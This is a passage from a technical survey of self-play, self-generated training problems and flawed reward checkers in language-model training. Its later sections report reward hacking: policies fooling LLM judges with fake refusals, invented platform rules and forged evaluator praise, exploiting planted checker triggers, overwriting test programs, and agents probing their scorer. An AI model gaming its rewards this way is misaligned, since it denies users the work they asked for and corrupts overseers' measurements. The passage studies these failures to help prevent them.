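The stability comes from a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for the average result of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\tau$. Every finite game of this kind has a *minimax value*,

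$$v^*=\max_\sigma\min_\tau u(\sigma,\tau)=\min_\tau\max_\sigma u(\sigma,\tau).$$

The first expression is the best average result that a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. The second is the lowest average to which an opponent can hold every possible player. No model appears in the calculation, so the rules alone determine $v^*$. If the players take each side equally often, $v^*$ is 0.

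*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy is from that guarantee. It is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can beat the minimax value:

$$e(\sigma)=\max_\tau u(\tau,\sigma)-v^*.$$

Exploitability passes the score-it-twice test because it is a maximum over all possible opponents, not just the current one. A strategy with an exploitability of 0 doesn't lose on average to any opponent.

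Self-play programs, however, train on results against one opponent rather than on exploitability itself, which their designers hope will fall as a consequence. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states, but an opponent that reliably beats a program shows that the program's exploitability is high.

### Cycles and averages in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability is easy to calculate in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If the player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has the maximum exploitability, 1.

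Suppose a program starts with rock and in each round switches to the best response to its current strategy. It goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but the exploitability stays at 1 forever. Paper scores +1 against the current strategy in the first round, 0 in the second and −1 in the third, although the rules have not changed.

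In *fictitious play*, a procedure from 1951, each round's move is instead the best response to the average of all past moves. If the program switches moves whenever two are equally good responses, it plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
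| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 303 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.003 |

The average approaches one third for each move, but the latest move never improves. A program that kept only its latest version would have an exploitability of 1 even after 303 rounds.

The averaging works for a general reason. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the strategy of picking one of the past strategies $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ at random before each game. When the minimax value is 0, its exploitability is

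$$e(\bar\sigma)=\max_\tau\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}u(\tau,\sigma_t).$$

The right-hand side is what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned per round against the same opponents. The program earned 0 because it was playing itself. So the exploitability of the average equals the program's *regret* per round, and any no-regret learning method drives that exploitability toward 0. The rules define the guarantee that this average approaches, whereas the data for Farina and Perdomo's mixture of prediction models could drift anywhere.

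Training against a population of past opponents achieves something similar, because a new version can't succeed by beating only the latest one. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a weaker safeguard: it replaced its current best player only if the new one won 55% of their games. A player cycling from rock to paper to scissors would pass that test at every step, because each move beats the one before it. But if scissors had to play rock and paper equally often, it would win only half its games and fail.

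AlphaZero dropped even the 55% test and always played with its latest weights. It still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways, but the result suggests that cycling is not a serious obstacle to playing well in ordinary games.

Most of these guarantees don't hold outside two-player zero-sum games. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A program that trains against itself will end up always keeping left if it starts out doing so 60% of the time, and always keeping right if it starts at 40%. As with a majority vote, the starting point decides the outcome. Both programs score perfectly against themselves after training, but they will crash if they meet each other.

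Averaging doesn't help these drivers either. Two copies that switch sides together every day always agree, but averaging their choices over time gives a strategy of picking a side at random, and two drivers who each do that agree only half the time.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a large rock-paper-scissors cycle at the highest level of Go. Its target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. One might not expect such a cycle among strong programs, because Go has no hidden information and a perfect player wouldn't need to randomize. The paper also mentions earlier work arguing that real games become less cyclic as skill increases.

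Researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

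They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a much more robust exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic* adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 *visits*, roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

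The adversary is a very weak Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to an average result of about +0.95. If the players take each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least about 0.95, nearly that of someone who always plays rock. KataGo can be this exploitable and still beat every human who plays normally, because exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against it.

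KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. But after more training against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence over a longer period and tried two others. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained specifically against each defended program.

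| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from cyclic positions | 512 | 91% (new, non-cyclic trick) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Practice against each new adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
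| New program with a vision transformer | Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made attacks more expensive or less reliable, and none prevented them. The nine-round defence is the most informative, because it resembles training against a population. Each new version trained partly on games against the latest adversary, and its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. With enough search, the final version beat all the adversaries from previous rounds, so the process did not go round in circles. But an adversary from outside the series, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. (At 4,096 visits this adversary won only 4%.)

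*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) provides some evidence that architecture matters more than the vision transformer result suggests. A network that combines a transformer with the usual convolutional design lowered the average probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. However, this result is against an existing adversary, and KataGo's own defence also looked strong until the adversary adapted.

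These attacks are consistent with the theorem about averages. Idealized self-play converges to an unexploitable strategy if the program responds well to every past opponent and keeps the average of its strategies. A real program keeps its latest network, and its updates improve its play mainly in positions that its own games reach. Games between two copies of KataGo are unlikely to produce the ring, so self-play provides few examples of how to defend it. Nine adversaries are also a tiny sample of the possible opponents in Go, whereas rock-paper-scissors has only three moves to cover.

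Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the weakness also appears in other Go programs, and in one with a different architecture. This is an argument by elimination, and they acknowledge that the cause may be deep learning more generally. They suggest methods that build up a population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles, or that aim at the equilibrium more directly, such as DeepNash, which scaled to the board game Stratego. Neither method had been through the same test in Go when they wrote.

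In all these games, fixed rules scored the result correctly and kept the definition of winning from changing, but they had no influence on which positions the program practised.

### When the model writes the problems

A language model can also generate its own practice by writing problems and then solving them. With a fixed checker, any given answer to any given problem gets the same score throughout training. But the average score is now

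$$F_t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of problems at step $t$. Because the model writes the problems, $q_t$ changes with the model, which breaks the premise that the mix of prompts stays the same.

The change is deliberate, since problems that were useful at the start soon become too easy. Most methods base the problem-writer's reward on how often the solver succeeds. In *Absolute Zero*, the writer's reward for a problem is $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. The reward for the same problem falls from 0.75 when the solver succeeds a quarter of the time to 0.25 when it succeeds three quarters of the time, and to 0 when it always succeeds. The solver's target is fixed while the writer's is model-dependent, even though a single model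 plays both roles.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, say that this reward favours moderately difficult problems. But the formula gives the most to the lowest success rate above zero. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.88, while one that it gets right four times earns 0.50. *SPICE*, a later method, has a reward with a real peak in the middle. If $p$ is the success rate, a valid problem earns

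$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

which is 1 at $p=0.5$, about 0.82 at one quarter or three quarters, and 0.37 at one in eight.

As in self-play, the training reward is a poor measure of progress because the problems get harder as the solver gets better. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, therefore froze one role at a time. The step-200 solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as it was given problems from later and later versions of the writer. On problems from the step-200 writer, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later versions of the solver. Both roles had improved considerably. Testing only the current solver on current problems would have partly hidden these changes, because they have opposite effects on the success rate.

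### Where the answers come from

A model that writes a problem also needs an answer to it. *Absolute Zero* gets the answer by running code. The model writes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver has to predict the output. In other tasks the solver sees the output and has to find an input that produces it, or sees some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

Suppose the model writes a program that counts divisors and chooses 60 as the input. Python returns 12, regardless of what most of the model's samples would have answered. If the task is to find an input that gives 12, the checker also accepts 72, because it runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing it with the original input. The model's mistakes can make a problem pointless, but they can't make its answer wrong. If the program mistakenly leaves out 1 and 60, Python returns 10, which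 is the right answer because the question is what that program returns.

This depends on the program behaving the same way every time, so Zhao and colleagues run each one twice and reject it if the outputs differ. The check is quick, but a program that gives an unusual output once in a hundred runs would still pass about 98% of the time.

Without any human-written problems, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on curated problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had trained only on code. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks similar to the training problems, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones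 kept improving. All three had the same checker, so a checker that never degrades isn't enough by itself to keep a model improving.

This approach is limited because most questions aren't about what a program returns. *R-Zero* (2025) is for subjects where no program can check the answer. Two copies of one language model, a Challenger and a Solver, train separately but in response to each other. The Challenger writes questions, and the answers come from a majority vote over the Solver's samples. He et al. therefore classify it with other majority-vote methods, and it shares their tendency to reinforce the model's own mistakes.

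The Challenger, which writes the problems, gets the highest reward for questions on which the Solver's confidence is about 50%. In *SPICE*, this means that half the Solver's answers match a reference answer from outside the Solver, whereas in *R-Zero* it means that half match the Solver's own most common answer. *R-Zero* therefore rewards the Challenger for finding questions on which the Solver's majority vote is least trustworthy.

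According to VentureBeat, the share of majority-vote answers that a much stronger language model judged correct fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% by the third. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a decline from 72% to 61% over three rounds for *VisPlay*, a similar method for models that process images. This decline is different from the collapse that majority voting causes on a fixed set of questions. The Solver may have improved on every individual question while its votes became less reliable on average, because the questions were harder. The effect on training is similar, though, since more of the reward goes to wrong answers.

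*SPICE* takes its answers from documents. The Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, writes a question and extracts the answer. The same model then has to answer as the Reasoner, without seeing the passage. This solves a problem that Liu and colleagues call information symmetry: a model that writes questions purely from memory can't ask itself about anything it doesn't already know. (In *Absolute Zero*, Python plays the part of the document, because it is easier to write a program than to work out its result by hand.)

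The documents are external, but the current model decides what to ask and which part of the text is the answer, and it can misread the passage. Liu and colleagues' claim that the documents ensure factual accuracy is therefore too strong. The Challenger's reward also doesn't separate hard questions from ambiguous ones. If a question has two defensible answers and the Reasoner splits evenly between them, the success rate is 50% and the Challenger gets the maximum reward. This is an inference from the formula, and how often it happens would depend on how well the Challenger's instructions prevent such questions.

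The same study compares the three methods most directly. Liu and colleagues ran *R-Zero* and *Absolute Zero* themselves, using the published code, on four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *SPICE* had the highest average on all four, with gains of 5.7 to 11.9 points over the base models on a mixture of mathematics and general reasoning. Improvement was limited when they removed the documents, and slower when they kept the Challenger fixed.

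This is good evidence that documents help, but it shows less clearly why. The documents supply both more reliable answers and a lot of new material, and the comparison changes both at once. It also puts *Absolute Zero* at a disadvantage, because that system practises only on code but was tested on graduate-level science questions. One experiment that could separate the two explanations would let the Challenger read the documents but take the answers from a majority vote.

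### Later methods

Several newer methods try to control the changing mix of problems or improve the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on *R-Zero* by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples. It then selects problems of medium difficulty from both the model's own pool and a human-written one. The human-written pool doesn't change with the model, so it anchors part of the mix even if the Challenger's questions become strange. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer-and-solver design to models that answer questions by searching, and reports that these models match or exceed strong supervised systems without human-written training questions. *LongZero* (2026) notes that others have extended self-written tasks to games and agents.

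*MM-Zero* (2026) addresses the worry that such loops soon stop improving. It trains models that process images, with separate roles for proposing problems, writing code and solving the problems. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three iterations. Average accuracy was still rising after five iterations, when it reached 56.6%. Five iterations are too few to rule out a later plateau or a collapse like those under majority voting.

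*Program-Verified Self-Evolution* goes further in separating the answers from the solver. A model called the parser turns an image into a structured list of claims, such as which objects it contains and their colours and positions. Fixed templates then write questions about the list and compute the answers by program, so the solver never votes on them. To train the parser, a visual checker examines its claims one at a time and scores each list by the share that pass. In one example, the parser calls a mug blue when it isn't and puts it on the wrong side of a book, so six of eight claims pass and the score is 0.75. The templates can't drift, but their answers are only as accurate as the list. If the checker had missed the colour mistake, the program would have computed "blue" as the correct answer, and training would have penalized a solver that described the mug correctly.

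## What happens when a fixed target is flawed

If a visual checker fails to detect that a mug is the wrong colour, and nobody changes the checker, it will miss the same error in every round of training. The trained model might end up about as wrong as the checker, or it might get worse the longer training continues. Researchers have found clear examples of both outcomes with fixed targets.

### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

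Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse the milder outcome. In their loop, a model generates data, a fixed verifier rejects some of it, and the next model trains on the rest. The model is a linear regression, in which each outcome is $y=x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise and the task is to estimate the true coefficients $\theta^*$. The verifier has a *knowledge centre* $\theta_c$, which is in effect its own estimate of $\theta^*$, and accepts a data point if

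$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\,\|x\|+\sigma_c.$$

A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$ is the verifier's bias, and the fixed target is wrong unless this bias is zero.

Suppose a model is estimating a single number. Its current estimate is 12, its samples scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts anything between 10 and 12, a range centred on 11. The accepted samples average 11.28, which becomes the next estimate, and the one after that is 11.08. With a looser verifier that accepts anything from 9 to 13, the estimate after the first round is 11.72, so it moves more slowly but still approaches 11. If the true value is 10, the model won't reach it with either verifier.

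In general, each round applies

$$\theta^{k+1}=T(\theta^k)+\eta_{k+1},$$

where $T$ is the effect of the filtering and $\eta$ is noise from using a finite sample. Yi and colleagues prove that $T$ is a contraction, which means that it moves any two estimates closer together, and that its fixed point is $\theta_c$. Let $d_k$ be the average squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. For some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

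$$d_k\le\rho^{2k}d_0+p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}}+\frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right),$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n_j$ is the number of accepted samples per coefficient in round $j$. The first term shrinks as the loop forgets its starting point. The second is sampling noise, and it vanishes only if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. With a constant $n$ per round, the bound levels off near $p\sigma^2\rho/\big(n(1-\rho^2)\big)$, which is small when $n$ is large. Without a verifier, $T$ leaves every estimate where it is, just as Hardt's loop does when all the training text is generated.

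The outcome depends on the size of the verifier's bias, $\Delta$. Suppose that samples are unlimited, each round halves the estimate's distance to the verifier's centre, and the starting estimate is right on average with a mean squared error of 1. The mean squared error after $k$ rounds is then $\rho^{2k}+(1-\rho^k)^2\Delta^2$, with $\rho=0.5$.

| Round | No bias | Mild bias ($\Delta=0.5$) | Strong bias ($\Delta=2$) |
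|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 3.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

If the verifier has no bias, the error disappears. With a mild bias, the error falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.25, because filtering at first removes the model's random error faster than it adds the verifier's systematic error. Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most realistic case, since no verifier is perfect. With a strong bias, the model gets worse from the first round. In this example, a biased verifier still helps in the long run if its bias is below 1, that is, if it is closer to the truth than a typical first estimate.

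Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then repeatedly retrained it on the 10% of its outputs for each digit that a separate network, the verifier, rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the generator degraded severely, and with weaker verifiers it plateaued early or declined. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off within 15 rounds, though its filter compared each summary with a human-written one and so was close to a gold reward.

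The proof covers only linear regression with carefully arranged inputs. It also relies on the shape of the verifier's errors. The accepted data always surround the verifier's centre, so at worst training reproduces that centre. A language model used as a judge doesn't limit the damage in this way, because it may accept some strange text that nobody thought to test, along with most good answers.

### A frozen judge and a cruder rule

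*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems against three different targets. The first was a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with a reference answer. The second was a frozen judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, which takes the question, the reference answer and the response as input. The third was the same judge with its weights updated throughout training.

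With the frozen judge, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 reached 58% and then fell below 52% around step 120, while its training reward shot up to nearly 1. At the end of the run, accuracy was 29.7% on MATH-500 and 31% on GSM8K, where the model had scored 74% before training. With the rule, the model finished at 57.6% on MATH-500, and with the updated judge it finished at 58.1%. (The paper prints an average of 38.9% over five benchmarks for the frozen-judge run, but the five scores average 29.2%.)

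Whether the target was fixed can't explain these results. The rule and the frozen judge were both fixed, but only one of them failed. Training with the updated judge succeeded even though that target changed.

Overall accuracy doesn't explain them either. On a benchmark of mathematical answers, the judge was right 89.4% of the time before training and the rule 79.9%. The benchmark has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so $J$ is twice the accuracy minus 1, or about 0.79 for the judge and 0.60 for the rule. A theory based only on $J$ would therefore favour the judge.

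The direction of the errors matters more. Of 549 correct answers, the rule accepted only 345, mostly because it couldn't read unusual formats, but it accepted just 15 of 549 wrong ones. A wrong rejection wastes a good solution and teaches the model, at most, to use a format that the rule can read. A wrong acceptance pays the model for a wrong answer, and the model can learn to produce more like it. (Rules can contain bugs of this kind too, and *Checking the Checkers* cites one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is at least 10,000.)

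The judge's benchmark accuracy was also measured on answers from other models, which were not trained to score well with it. Zhou's frozen judge likewise accepted more wrong answers after the model's training than before it.

### Which errors a policy finds

In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of such errors by planting them in an otherwise correct checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the trigger was instead an answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

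The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when it tries, for an average reward of 0.6, but doesn't try when it uses the trigger. Using a trigger that always works would raise its average reward to 1, while using one that works half the time would lower it to 0.5.

An exploit that is rare at first can be easier to learn than an equally rare solution, because the same trigger may work on every question. If a model answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 samples, a group of sixteen samples will usually not contain a correct answer, and finding one helps mainly with that question. With 512 outputs per step, as in the training of R1-Zero, a trigger that works on every question and appears once in 1,000 outputs turns up about every second step, and each success reinforces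 the same behaviour.

Chance also affects whether training on a flawed target fails. In another experiment in the survey, a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics, and 5 of 10 repeated runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to output nothing. In a study of eight biases planted in judges, models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A short run with no sign of reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

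### Frozen and live confidence scores

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a fixed and a moving version of the same score. It trains models to maximize self-certainty, a reward for confident predictions. In one run, the current model computes the score, and in the other, a frozen copy of the base model does.

Training with the frozen score failed first, when the model learned around update 100 to append another problem, already solved, to its answer. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed, while training with the live score remained stable.

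Predictable padding can raise self-certainty because the score is an average over tokens. With a frozen scorer, the model can raise its score only by changing the text, and padding is an easy way to do that. With a live scorer, the model can also raise its score by becoming more confident in its real solutions, which may reduce the benefit of padding. Zhao and colleagues credit the way the score changes along with the model, but they don't isolate this mechanism.

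In the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, freezing the votes made training steadier. Any output that ends in the stored answer gets the maximum reward of 1, so padding it doesn't raise the reward. Frozen self-certainty, however, gives a score to any text, so the model can keep searching for text that scores higher. Freezing removes the feedback in both cases, but if the score has a weakness, freezing also keeps it in place for the model to find.

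According to *Checking the Checkers*, the live score also worked only briefly, holding for 150 steps in this study but collapsing in longer runs elsewhere. It failed even in the original study when Zhao and colleagues optimized self-certainty directly as a loss function instead of using it as a reward. Training can then raise the score by changing the model's confidence in a given text, without the model finding better text. In the notation of the fixed-reward argument, the update now includes the $\Delta\varphi$ term that ordinary training leaves out.

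### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural response to the failure of frozen judges is to use better ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests whose answers no rule can check. They took the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict them on a scale from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, after learning to imitate the large model's reasoning. All of them stayed frozen while three policies trained against them.

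Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the large model rose and then fell. A bigger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judge criteria that the large model wrote for each request.

With the reasoning judges, the large model's scores for the policies rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The judges' measured agreement with the large model would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, but only the reasoning judge led to high scores from the large model.

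Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of a successful policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy generated a refusal on the claimed grounds that platform rules forbade such writing. It then added a marker that supposedly ended the response, praise for the refusal written as if by an evaluator, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but the large model still failed to detect it.

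The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It had learned to invent requirements that its own response met and add them to the user's request, so that GPT-4.1 penalized the other response for missing them.

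This probably happened because the reasoning judges had copied the large model closely enough to miss the same flaws. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the large model's reasoning to imitate, the policies went back to fooling only the judge they trained with. The large model also gave higher scores to policies trained with a judge that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring than to those trained with judges that wrote about 40 or 200. As in the regression theorem, training moved toward whatever the verifier accepts. In this case that included refusals to do the work, and the experiment would have looked like a success to anyone who trusted the large model's scores.

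### Should the reward change with the policy?

These failures have led some researchers to argue that a reward should not stay fixed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this case for creative writing and role-play in *EvoRS*. They argue that a reward that works for the first policy can fail later because the policy learns to exploit it, produces new kinds of response that the reward doesn't cover, or satisfies it so well that all the responses score alike, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

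Their system includes a designer, an AI agent that reviews the reward every five training steps. It reads recent outputs and their scores, diagnoses a problem and proposes several changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the method for combining scores. It then rescores the same outputs under the old and new versions of the reward. A new version replaces the old one only if it fixes the diagnosed problem without spoiling the rewards for good outputs. Between reviews, the reward stays fixed, much like the targets in deep Q-learning.

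On a role-play benchmark, one training method raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.9 to 65.7, while two methods with fixed criteria lowered it to about 60. The first method's advantage was much smaller on writing, where it scored 57.0 compared with 56.5 for the best fixed method. Training can also change qualities that the reward doesn't capture. In role-play, one of the fixed methods raised character fidelity from 60.5 to 62.5 but lowered storyline quality from 59.9 to 55.1.

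One test used the final version of the reward from the start and never changed it. The role-play score was 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's. So the fixed methods hadn't failed merely because they started with a worse reward. But a reward adapted to a late policy may train an early one poorly, for example if it focuses on faults that the early policy doesn't have. The result supports changing the reward during training, but it doesn't show that the changes would keep helping over a much longer run.

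The evaluation also relied on three language models as judges, and Liu and colleagues showed that the same trick can work on different judges. Somewhat better evidence comes from the evaluation's count of outputs with types of reward hacking that the researchers had defined in advance and hidden from the designer. These appeared in 6.5% of the writing outputs with the changing reward, 13.8% with a fixed general rubric and 7.7% before training.

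*Cooper* may look like further support for changing the reward, but the judge in that experiment did not learn from its own opinions. For each problem, Hong and colleagues picked a response $y^+$ that the rule accepted. Another language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the rule confirmed that the new version, $y^-$, was wrong. The judge then learned to score the first response higher by minimizing

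$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,a,y^+)-R(x,a,y^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is the judge's score, $a$ is the reference answer and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. When the rule accepted a response, it was right 96% of the time. The judge moved, but the standard for correcting it stayed outside the loop.

The judge's benchmark accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout training, so the updates probably closed the particular gaps that the policy would otherwise have exploited, rather than making the judge more accurate in general. Finer grading is unlikely to explain the success, because rounding the judge's scores to 0 or 1 barely affected the policy's results. The updated judge beat the rule alone by only about half a point on average over five benchmarks, so most of its benefit came from avoiding the collapse.

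EvoRS has no reference answers, so it depends on the designer to recognize bad outputs that scored well. It helps that the designer is separate from the policy, but its diagnosis is still a language model's judgment. The planted-error experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests how much outside correction a loop may need. With a correct checker on every tenth step, a run that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

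A target can also change in useful ways when training includes no correct answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model judging the solutions. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that pointed out flaws in the solution before the judge decided. If a share $r$ of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of $r$ and the critic received $1-r$.

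The target was model-dependent even though the judge's weights never changed, because the judge's votes depended on the critic. A wrong solution might get six of eight votes when the critic is weak and two of eight after the critic has learned to find the error. This dependence makes it harder for the solver to get credit for wrong solutions, because the critic gets more reward for exposing a mistake than for missing it.

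With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Rewards from correct answers gave 77.3%. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to solving problems. But slower training alone less obviously explains the higher peak.

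The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques at 150 words. This restored the balance but limited how clearly the critic could explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but giving the solver an extra round to reply made up for this.

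### When the model can reach the checker

A fixed checker can lose its independence if the model can alter what the checker reads. Write the score as $V(x,y,m)$, where $m$ is everything else the checker uses, such as a file of tests or a log of results. A model that only writes text cannot change $m$, but a coding agent that can edit files may be able to. The score then depends on the model even though $V$ does not change.

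The effect depends on whether the edits last. Suppose an agent replaces the tests with an empty file, and the training program restores the original before each attempt. An output that includes this edit passes at step 0 and at step 1,000, so the target is fixed but not external. If nobody restores the file, every later program passes, including programs that failed before. The model's edit has changed the score that the same output gets, so the target is not fixed either.

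Falsified records, such as a forged log entry, create the same problem. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that agents involved in a security incident that July seemed to be trying to learn how their scorer worked, though this happened during an evaluation, not in training.

Training can reinforce such behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which models could overwrite the program that tested their work. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In another version, six models first imitated example solutions, only 1.2% of which overwrote the program. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six started overwriting it, and their real performance collapsed.

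A model that fails to tamper with its evaluator may still succeed later. In a different study in the survey, models tried to rewrite the evaluator and failed, went back to solving problems for a while, and later succeeded in rewriting it. This was most likely when the problems were too hard for the models to earn much reward by solving them. One small model attacked the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. When the researchers reduced the advantage of outputs whose internal activations resembled those of known shortcuts, the model attacked the evaluator in 24.9% of its attempts and solved 12.0% of the problems.

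Restricting access deals with the cause more directly. In an evaluation of agents that use tools, securing the graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.
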